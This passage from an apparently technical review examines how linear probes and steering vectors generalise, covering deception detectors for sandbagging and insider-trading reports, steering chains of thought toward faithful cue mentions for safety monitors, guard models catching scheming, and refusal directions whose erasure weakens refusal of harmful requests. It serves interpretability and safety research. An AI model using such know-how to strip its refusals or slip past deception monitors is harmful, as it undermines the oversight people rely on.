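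Even narrow training data may contain a direction that transfers. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted probes for Llama-3.1-8B to a few principal components of the training activations. With the right components, the probes nearly matched ones trained on the test data. Choosing the components without the test data was harder. When a language model judged each component by the text that activated it most and least, the method closed 78% of the gap on insider trading reports, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

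Running many targeted detectors side by side increases false positives. If 16 detectors each flag 1% of honest answers independently, together they flag about 15%. The real figure would probably be lower, because many of Natarajan and colleagues' probes give similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84–0.97 with one another, so one detector could probably replace all six. The counterfeiting probe behaved differently from the rest, so an operator worried about counterfeiting would have more reason to train a separate detector for it.

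## Steering with a direction when the prompt changes

An operator who steers a chatbot does not control what its users write. The direction comes from one set of prompts, but it has to work under other system prompts, on other tasks and with users who ask for the opposite of the steered behavior. Researchers usually call a direction used this way a steering vector, because its length matters as well as its angle.

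### Steerability and relative steerability

Tan and colleagues measure a vector's effect by its steerability. They compute the average logit difference (target answer minus the other answer) at seven steering strengths and fit a straight line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength raises the logit difference by about 2, and a negative slope means that steering shifts the model away from the target answer.

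To measure transfer, they extract a vector $v_A$ in one prompt setting, apply it in another setting $B$, and divide its slope by that of a vector extracted in $B$ itself:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

Suppose setting $B$ adds an instruction against the behaviour, and the average logit differences there are as follows.

| Strength $\lambda$ | With $v_B$, extracted in $B$ | With $v_A$, extracted elsewhere |
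|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| −1.0 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| −0.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Slope | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The relative steerability is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, so the transferred vector keeps 60% of the effect. The slope does not depend on the model's unsteered preference. If that preference had been −5 instead of −1, neither vector would have changed the model's answer, but the slopes would still be 1.2 and 2.0.

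Tan and colleagues take two precautions with the ratio. They rescale all vectors to the same length, because a longer one would otherwise look better. When relating the ratio to other measures, they leave out settings where the denominator is below 0.25, because the ratio would be mostly noise. Neither step shows whether inputs differ in their slopes. A slope of 1.2 could mean that every input has a slope of 1.2, or that 80% have a slope of 2 and 20% have a slope of −2.

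### Forty datasets and two chat models

Earlier studies had mostly tested steering vectors on prompts similar to the ones used to create them. Tan and colleagues ran the first broad test on changed prompts, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most datasets cover a single trait, such as openness or a desire for power.

The changed prompts included an added sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In two of the four tests, the vector was extracted from ordinary prompts and was tested on prompts with such a sentence in the user's message. In the other two, the system prompt encouraged the trait during extraction and the user's message discouraged it during the test, or the reverse.

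Datasets whose vectors steered well in the extraction setting also tended to steer well after the change (rank correlation 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen). A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect. Effects were smaller on average in the new settings, especially for Qwen. Datasets where steering failed both times also raise the correlation somewhat.

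Which datasets steered well depended surprisingly little on the model. The datasets' steerability in Llama and in Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.769 in the extraction setting and 0.586 outside it.

Steering transferred somewhat better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlation between relative steerability and the gap in unsteered behaviour was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but Tan and colleagues still find it worrying because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show. The gap correlated much more strongly with the cosine similarity of the vectors extracted in the two settings (−0.63 and −0.86). So a change of prompt can greatly change the direction of the extracted vector without an equally predictable loss of steering.

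### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even without a change of prompt, steering moved the model away from the target answer on nearly half the inputs in several datasets. Tan and colleagues call these inputs anti-steerable. This is a more serious problem, and average results hide it. A poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures, because repeating the layer search on the worst datasets gave the same best layer in almost every case.

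The answer format explains part of the variation between inputs. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was (A) or (B), and whether it was "Yes" or "No", so the vector should not have encoded either. Vectors still generally had more effect when the target was "Yes". The bias between letters depended on the dataset. A vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the target was (B), and one for self-awareness worked better when it was (A). These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

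Recalibrating the model's answers would not remove such a bias, because calibration corrects a model that picks A too often, and here the model's response to steering depends on the letter.

### Geometric predictors of unreliable steering

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in February 2026), Braun looks for the cause in the activations used for extraction. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 pairs of examples for extraction and 500 questions for testing. Each pair gives one activation difference, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Two properties of the activations predicted which datasets would produce vectors that steer well.

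One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and $s$. It also shows up in the vector's length, because differences that point different ways cancel. If every difference $\Delta_i$ has the same length $L$, then

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{L\lVert s\rVert} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{L}$$

In the most steerable datasets, the individual difference vectors were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If the difference vectors within a dataset are all the same length, which is roughly true, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

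Answer letters can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose the first dimension encodes the behaviour and the second encodes the letter. Half the differences are $(1, 2)$, because the target answer is A, and half are $(1, -2)$, because it is B. The steering vector is their average, $(1, 0)$, so the letter cancels as intended, but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the vector. Braun regards the biases that Tan and colleagues found as one case of this general problem.

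The other predictor is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. This is the separation from the transfer formula, computed on the extraction data. Datasets with greater separation had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

A classifier's direction is less informative here. Logistic regression separated the two groups almost completely even in the least steerable datasets, but Braun measured this on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifier. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, even if they are labelled at random.

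Braun also varied the extraction prompts in seven ways, adding instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions but had similar average effects. Vectors from every prompt type moved 29–43% of inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Effects on individual inputs were much less consistent between prompt types than the average effects, and were sometimes negatively correlated. An input that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore respond correctly to another.

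These variations also show the limits of directional agreement as a predictor. Adding an instruction raised agreement so much that, for most datasets, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but steering did not become more reliable. This is probably because all the positive prompts in a dataset then share one instruction and all the negative ones share its opposite, so the differences agree partly because of the instruction's wording. Agreement helps to compare datasets under one prompt format, but raising it doesn't necessarily improve a vector.

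Braun concludes that better extraction data probably can't fix the unreliable behaviours, because the model doesn't represent them along a single direction. Correlations from one model and one test format can't establish this, and Braun acknowledges that they don't prove a cause. In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues are also unsure whether the findings apply to methods that do more than add a constant vector.

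### From short answers to summaries and emails

Multiple-choice tests make effects easy to measure, but people mostly use chat models to write. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted 36 vectors for writing styles from answers to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with these vectors as the models summarised documents or wrote emails.

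Many styles became weaker in the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that because summaries are impersonal, it may be harder to steer models towards a distinctive style when they write them.

Some of the change may come from the measurement, because one language model graded the short answers from 0 to 100 and another graded the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Tweet style was also among the least effective vectors on the short questions, which left it more room to improve. The comparison is better evidence that the ranking of styles changes with the task than of how much effect each vector loses.

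### Faithful chains of thought

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is useful to a safety monitor only if it mentions what influenced the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, and steered them toward mentioning the cue. The four cues were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grading and an unethical insider tip. The questions came from the benchmarks BBH, GPQA and MMLU.

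Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. The table shows that model's results for the professor's opinion cue, with each vector tested on the benchmark it came from. Hidden use is the share of answers that mention no cue, among those that choose the cue's option.

| Benchmark | Began to mention the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Hidden use, before and after |
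|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% |

The model chose the cue's option about as often as before, so steering did not simply make the cue more persuasive. In Gemma-3 4B, the net change was close to zero on every benchmark. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering helped only on GPQA, and only with some cues.

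Where steering worked, it transferred well. A vector extracted from one cue or benchmark had about the same effect on a second as a vector extracted from the second, which is a relative steerability near 1. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.87 with the test cue's own effect and at 0.11 with the training cue's. For benchmarks, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. The high correlations are inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. With separate halves of the questions, they fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for benchmarks, though Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the smaller samples. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU worked on GPQA even though they had no effect on BBH or MMLU.

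Two results make it less certain that this broad transfer comes from a faithfulness feature common to all these vectors. The BBH vector in Gemma-3 12B was nearly perpendicular to the MMLU vector (cosine 0.04) but still worked on MMLU. Tripling the strength also barely changed the gains on MMLU, which were 28, 26 and 28 points at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Pushing a model further along a faithfulness direction should normally have a larger effect, unless the effect had already levelled off at the lowest strength. Some of the gain might come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this, but Nguyen and colleagues list no such test among their experiments.

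### Why good reading does not guarantee good steering

Reading depends on how the examples differ, and steering depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference, which gives the change in the model's preference per unit of change in each dimension of the activation. For a small strength $\lambda$, adding $\theta$ changes the preference by about

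$$\lambda\, g \cdot \theta$$

The steerability of $\theta$ is then roughly the average of $g \cdot \theta$ over the test inputs.

Suppose the means of the positive and negative examples differ by $(3, 1)$, with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and the later layers use only the second dimension, so $g = (0, 1)$. The difference in means has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for the direction $(0, 1)$. But at equal length, $(0, 1)$ steers about three times as strongly, because the later layers don't use the first dimension, even though it correlates with the concept. If $g$ were $(-0.5, 1)$, adding the difference in means would push the model the wrong way, since $-0.5 \times 3 + 1 = -0.5$.

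The gradient also changes with the prompt, so the same vector can have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. This would explain anti-steerable inputs, and why the "yes" direction in Lampinen and colleagues' work reversed its effect after a long conversation. It also fits the finding that the effect on chains of thought depends on the test setting. Relative steerability partly corrects for such changes, because both vectors in the ratio are subject to the same gradients.

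*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Gemma-2-2B. The model was asked about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia, a made-up country. The difference in means separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A direction that favours cautious opening words over confident ones, built from the model's output weights, reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

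The result was different for output format. A direction built from the output weights for two formatting symbols detected whether the model would wrap its data in code markers, and steering with it prevented the wrapping every time. None of 100 random directions prevented it. This success is not very surprising, because output weights turn the final activation into logits, so a direction taken from them and added in the last few layers is almost certain to have a large $g \cdot \theta$.

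Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one did not predict steerability. For invented entities, the difference in means was nearly perpendicular to a direction that promotes refusal, but a difference in means for output format was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format well.

Nguyen and colleagues found no relation across four cues on GPQA between how well a probe detected mentions of a cue and how well steering worked. In Gemma-3 12B, the cue with the highest AUROC had the smallest steering effect. However, the four AUROCs ranged only from 0.61 to 0.66, with about 140 test questions each, so the differences could be noise.

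*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a model answer correctly more often, including probe weights, a difference in means and vectors trained for the purpose. Adding these directions affected the model's output, but none consistently improved its accuracy on new questions. The evaluations were small, so they could have missed a modest gain.

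## Several directions for one concept

Two stimulus sets for the same concept can give very different vectors. Braun and colleagues tested seven prompt formats that used the same questions and steered about equally well on average. They report that cosines between the formats' vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If the behaviour had exactly one direction and every format found it, the cosines would all be close to 1.

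### Four explanations for a low cosine

Sampling noise is the simplest explanation. A difference in means from $n$ examples per class equals the true difference $\theta$ plus an error, and in thousands of dimensions many small errors add up to a long vector. Errors from separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $\theta$, so two independent estimates have a cosine of about

$$c_n = \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)/n}$$

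where $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the total variance within a class. If two samples of 32 agree at 0.77, for example, two samples of 128 should agree at about 0.93. Braun and colleagues found that vectors for a single format varied widely with 5–30 examples but had cosines above 0.99 with 200–500. They trained the seven vectors on 250 examples each, so noise can't explain a cosine of 0.07.

The stimulus sets may also contain different confounds. Suppose one set gives the vector $(1, 2, 0)$ and another gives $(1, 0, 2)$, where the first dimension is the concept and the other two are confounds. The vectors have the same concept component, but their cosine is only 0.2, and more data from the same two sources won't raise it.

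Or the concept may have distinct parts that share a name but that the model represents separately, as with the general and specific truth directions described earlier. A vector may also combine a part shared across contexts, such as languages, with a part specific to one context. Whether something counts as part of the concept depends on the researcher's purpose. Harmfulness is a confound for someone who wants a direction for refusal in general, but part of the concept for someone who wants a direction for refusing harmful requests.

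Finally, many vectors may have the same effect on the model. If the later layers use only the second dimension, steering with $(0, 1)$ and with $(5, 1)$ changes the output in the same way, though the cosine between them is 0.2. Training can produce such different vectors even from identical data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering vectors trained by gradient descent to make a model treat a meaningless name as a function, such as division by four. Repeating the training with new random seeds gave vectors with low cosines to one another.

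Vectors also need to come from the same layer to be comparable. Nguyen and colleagues took each steering vector for Gemma-3 12B from the layer where it worked best. The vectors for three of their four cues had cosines of 0.49–0.82 with one another, and the fourth did not align with the others. Difference-in-means vectors for the cues, all computed at one middle layer, had an average cosine of 0.88. The BBH vector that was nearly perpendicular to the MMLU one came from layer 3, so the angle between them may be due more to layer depth than to the benchmarks.

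### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Researchers often describe a single "refusal direction" that separates refusing from answering in chat models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) show how much this direction depends on which groups of requests are contrasted. They sorted requests to Gemma-2-9B into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The difference in means between any two groups gives a direction.

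The main reference direction is the average activation on 11,872 refused harmful requests minus the average on 8,048 answered harmless ones. The table compares directions estimated from small samples of the main data with this reference direction and with directions from a separate dataset, XSTest.

| Direction from the main data | Compared with | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | The same contrast, all main data | 0.96 |
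| Refused harmless − answered harmless | Refused harmful − answered harmless, all main data | 0.10 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | The same contrast, XSTest | 0.70 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Refused harmless − answered harmless, XSTest | 0.53 |
| Refused harmless − answered harmless | The same contrast, XSTest | 0.15 |

The cosine of 0.96 comes from samples of only 32 requests per group (a summary table in the paper gives 0.92), so sampling noise matters little for this contrast. Replacing the refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones lowers the cosine to 0.10, although both contrasts subtract answered requests from refused ones.

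Noise doesn't explain that drop. When Joad and colleagues split the data and estimated each direction twice, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.92 for the harmful contrast and 0.77 for the harmless one. If both contrasts had the same true direction, the cosine between their estimates should be about $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.77} = 0.84$. Dividing the observed cosine of 0.10 by 0.84 to correct for noise gives 0.12, which is also the cosine they found after averaging the repeated estimates of each direction.

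Perhaps the harmful contrast combines harmfulness and refusal, while the harmless one contains refusal alone. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues have found evidence for such a split. According to *Minionese* (2026), they extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful even when it doesn't refuse.

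But the cosines do not fit a simple sum of harmfulness and refusal. Subtracting answered harmful requests from refused harmful ones should also isolate refusal, so the result should be parallel to the harmless contrast. The cosine between them was only 0.28. This may be because sorting requests by the model's own behaviour gives each contrast its own confounds. A harmless request that the model refuses probably sounds dangerous, and a harmful request that it answers probably looks innocent.

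XSTest gives similar results. It contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs. The direction separating refused from answered harmless requests in XSTest is more similar to the main direction for harmful requests (0.53) than to the direction for the same contrast in the main data (0.15). This is probably because XSTest's refused requests share vocabulary with harmful ones. The XSTest direction was computed from only 23 refused requests, so noise lowers both figures, but it would lower them by the same factor and can't explain why the first is higher.

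### Refusing for different reasons

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that ask for something the model can't do, or that treat it as a person. Joad and colleagues extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95. Across categories, the cosines ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes.

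Most cosines between categories were about 0.4–0.6, which may not indicate partial agreement. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the average for the same pool of answered harmless requests. If the averages for two refusal categories and for that pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two difference vectors meet at 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5. Two unrelated categories could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 just because they share a negative set. Values far from 0.5 are more informative, and they separate the directions mainly into harmful requests and impossible or unclear requests.

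The source dataset does not explain this grouping. The direction for unsafe requests from the CoCoNot dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the crime direction from another dataset, but only 0.55–0.72 with the directions for CoCoNot's other categories. Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every category covers many topics, and Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts of some categories to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the topic the same. They then extracted new directions and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests. In one of six tests, refusals citing the model's limits rose from 6 to 26. In the other five, the number of refusals giving the intended reason changed by between −3 and +7. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six tests strongly supports this.

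At high strength, steering with any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe refusal as a single control knob that many directions can turn, but any two directions will look alike once both make the model refuse nearly everything. At about a third of that strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Its stated reasons for refusing also depended on the direction. It always cited its own limits when steered with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, and always cited safety when steered with the one from general harmful requests.

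### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They found these regions by optimisation, without contrasting prompts. Starting from $N$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they define a cone as

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

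The set of all combinations of some basis vectors with non-negative coefficients is a concept cone for refusal if every direction in it passes two tests. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it (removing the activation's component along it) must make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting one basis vector could cancel the effect of another.

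Two perpendicular vectors can each produce the behaviour because the later layers may respond to both. Let $g$ again be the gradient, now of the model's preference for refusing. If $g = (1, 1)$, the perpendicular vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each raise the preference by 1, and the unit vector halfway between them raises it by 1.41. The vector $(1, -1)$ lies outside the cone and has no effect.

The same picture limits how many such vectors there can be. For any perpendicular vectors of length 1,

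$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g \cdot b_i)^2 \le \lVert g \rVert^2$$

so if all $N$ have equal effects, each has at most $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the effect of the best direction. That is 71% for two vectors and 45% for five. A model with a single best direction for refusal would therefore have a cone around it too, as long as a weaker effect still counts as controlling refusal. A cone does not by itself prove that the model has several refusal mechanisms.

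Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters). They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and the weakest had less effect in cones with more dimensions, as the inequality would suggest. In Gemma-2-2B, the decline was steep beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for perpendicular directions (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one). The search may also have missed other regions that control refusal.

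### Perpendicular is not the same as independent

If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, erasing $v$ from an activation leaves its projection onto $u$ unchanged, but only at the layer where $v$ is erased. Suppose an activation is $(3, 1)$ and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving $(3, 4)$. If the first dimension is erased before that layer, the activation becomes $(0, 1)$ and the layer leaves it at $(0, 1)$. The erasure has lowered the second dimension of the output from 4 to 1, although the two dimensions are perpendicular.

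Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ in a chosen set,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } u}, v\big)$$

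Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation, and $x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}$ is the activation when the experimenter erases $v$ at every layer. Checking this condition reveals any violation caused by later computation, which checking perpendicularity can miss.

Adding this condition to the optimisation produced several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each still affected refusal much more than a random vector did, though those found later had less effect. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing several together had more effect than erasing one. These results are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are, because directions that merely share one gradient would tend to weaken each other in later layers.

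However, the researchers optimised all the directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. The condition also compares only how strongly each direction is present, so two independent directions could still feed the same computation through other parts of the activation. Changes to the prompt alone could alter how strongly the first direction was present, which suggests that at least this direction lies in a part of the space the model uses.

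### Non-identifiability of steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can never single out one steering vector. For a prompt $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. Steering with $v$ at a small strength $\lambda$ changes the logits by about $\lambda J(x)v$. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then for any number $\beta$

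$$J(x)(v + \beta v_0) = J(x)v$$

Infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, then have the same effect as $v$. In statistical terms, $v$ is not identifiable from the outputs.

The conclusion requires a $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt, but the proof treats $J$ as one fixed matrix. In a real model, $J$ changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Even for a single prompt, an exact $v_0$ need not exist, because there are many more logits than activation dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that 86–94% of the space has no effect in practice, but they measured how activations vary across 200 prompts, not how the later layers respond. Two hundred activations can span at most 200 of the thousands of dimensions, so most of the space would have looked inert regardless of how the model used it. They acknowledge that they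 did not formally check whether the directions in which activations barely vary are the same as those the later layers ignore.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a steering vector from 50 prompt pairs, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and steered the model with the sum. Classifiers then scored the model's answers to 100 new prompts. Over ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed from those for the original vector by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. No trait averaged above 0.19, and they count anything below 0.2 as negligible.

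A model with no inert directions could give the same result. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector, including the gradient of the trait score. Adding it should barely move that score, even if it changes the output in many other ways. Measurements of the next-token logits suggest that the output did change. A perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved Qwen's logits 85–105% as far as the steering vector did, and Llama's 54–84% as far.

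Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further than adding a perpendicular vector to it did. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a step $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding the perpendicular one. Length alone would make the change from adding 71% of the change from replacing, and in Qwen it was 67–73%.

In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations for each trait. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors pointing largely in opposite directions gave similar scores. They may work through different parts of the activation, or neither may have changed sentiment much, so the unsteered score is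 needed to interpret the comparison. The equivalence was also weaker in a test of different prompt environments, where adding a perpendicular vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

Their main conclusion about meaning still holds. Successful steering does not show that the whole vector represents the concept, because part of it may do nothing. This does not make the choice of vector arbitrary, since for a fixed $J$, all the equivalent vectors have the same active component and differ only in their inert additions. A difference in means also remains unambiguous as a description of the data, because the two sets of activations determine it completely.

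The inert part still matters for generalization. In the example with $(0, 1)$ and $(5, 1)$, the two vectors steer identically, but reading with $(5, 1)$ mostly measures the first dimension. If the later layers use that dimension on a new kind of prompt, the two vectors will also steer differently.

### Telling the explanations apart

No single test separates all four explanations, but each predicts a different pattern of results.

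| Explanation | Two halves of one stimulus set | Both directions extracted again from data without the confounds | Erasing one direction | Steering effects on individual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Disagree, but less with more data | Agree, given enough data | Weakens the other | Similar |
| Different confounds | Agree | Agree | Hard to interpret | Often differ |
| Distinct parts | Agree | Still differ | Leaves the other working | Often differ |
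| Many vectors with one effect | Agree for differences in means | May agree or differ | Often weakens the other in later layers | The same |

Resampling takes the least work of the tests, so it should come first. Split each set in half, compute a direction from each half, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the cosines between the two halves' directions in the first and second set. If the two sets differ only by noise, the cosine between their directions should be about $\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$, so only a lower value needs another explanation.

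Cross-testing means scoring each direction on the dataset used to extract the other, and then on new data where the suspected confounds vary independently of the concept. The score should be an AUROC, because directions with a low cosine similarity can still transfer well, as Ying and colleagues found with truth probes. If both directions do worse on the new data than on their own datasets, and directions extracted from the new data agree, the original datasets had different confounds. If the new directions still differ, the concept probably has distinct parts.

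Erasing one direction leaves activations along any perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, so an erasure test has to measure the effect on the other direction in later layers or in the model's behaviour. When Joad and colleagues erased a direction for harmful requests in Gemma, the model still refused 34–45% of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanising requests it had refused before. These refusals must depend partly on something else. Erasure is less informative about directions that mix a concept with a confound, because it removes some of each.

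Two vectors have the same effect only if they change the same prompts in the same way. Testing this requires moderate strengths, more than one measure of the output, and comparisons with the unsteered model and with random vectors of equal length. Braun found that the vectors from the seven prompt formats often affected individual inputs differently, so they were not equivalent. Noise has also been ruled out as the cause, so the formats probably either introduced different confounds, such as the wording of the added instructions, or captured different parts of each behaviour. Extracting the vectors again from data that varies the instructions independently of the behaviour would help show which explanation is right.

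## Extracting directions from many contexts so that they transfer

If each stimulus set has its own confounds, the simplest remedy is to extract one direction from many sets at once, so that the confounds partly cancel. Other methods also take into account which context each example came from. Some of these look for a direction that works equally well in every context, and one separates the shared part of a concept from the parts specific to each context.

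### Pooling varied data

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on a single dataset, TruthfulQA, in LLaMA2-7B-chat. It classified 82% of answers correctly on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which cover three other kinds of task (answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences). Logistic regression averaged 69.2% and the difference in means 70.5%, while asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%. The difference in means reached 77.1% in Mistral-7B and 73.9% in LLaMA2-13B-chat, although asking the 13B model did almost as well (72.7%). These probes read selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Their accuracy was at least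 three points higher than that of probes reading the residual stream.

Liu and colleagues found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as they added kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800, so about 400 examples from 41 datasets were enough. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) objects that finding so many datasets is still a lot of work, and that the direction's causal effect on the model is untested.

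Pooling datasets can't remove a confound that they share. When a dataset didn't include wrong answers, Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 to write them, so their probe may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4's writing.

Results from other detectors are mixed. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector trained on four datasets together did well on all four, but this doesn't test transfer because the detector had trained on every dataset it was tested on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) cites earlier probes that were trained on two tasks and failed on a third. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies guard models, which are whole language models trained to flag bad conversations. More varied training data reliably helped them catch scheming, but it had little effect on how well they caught some other failures,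 or even made them worse at it. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends giving up on broad detectors for now and defining the target more narrowly.

### Looking for a direction that works everywhere

Pooling also keeps a confound that points the same way in every context, even if its strength varies. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, and camels stand on sand at the same rates. A classifier trained on all the photographs can still rely on the background.

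Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The background fails this test because the odds of a cow given grass are 4 to 1 in one country and 9 to 1 in the other, so no single set of weights is right for both. The animal's shape passes if it is equally reliable in both countries. In practice, IRM adds a penalty whenever scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in some environment.

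V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises the variance of the losses across environments. It penalises the background rule because that rule is wrong 20% of the time in one country and 10% in the other. The method may increase the loss in the easiest environment to even out the losses, which is counterproductive if some environments are inherently harder than others.

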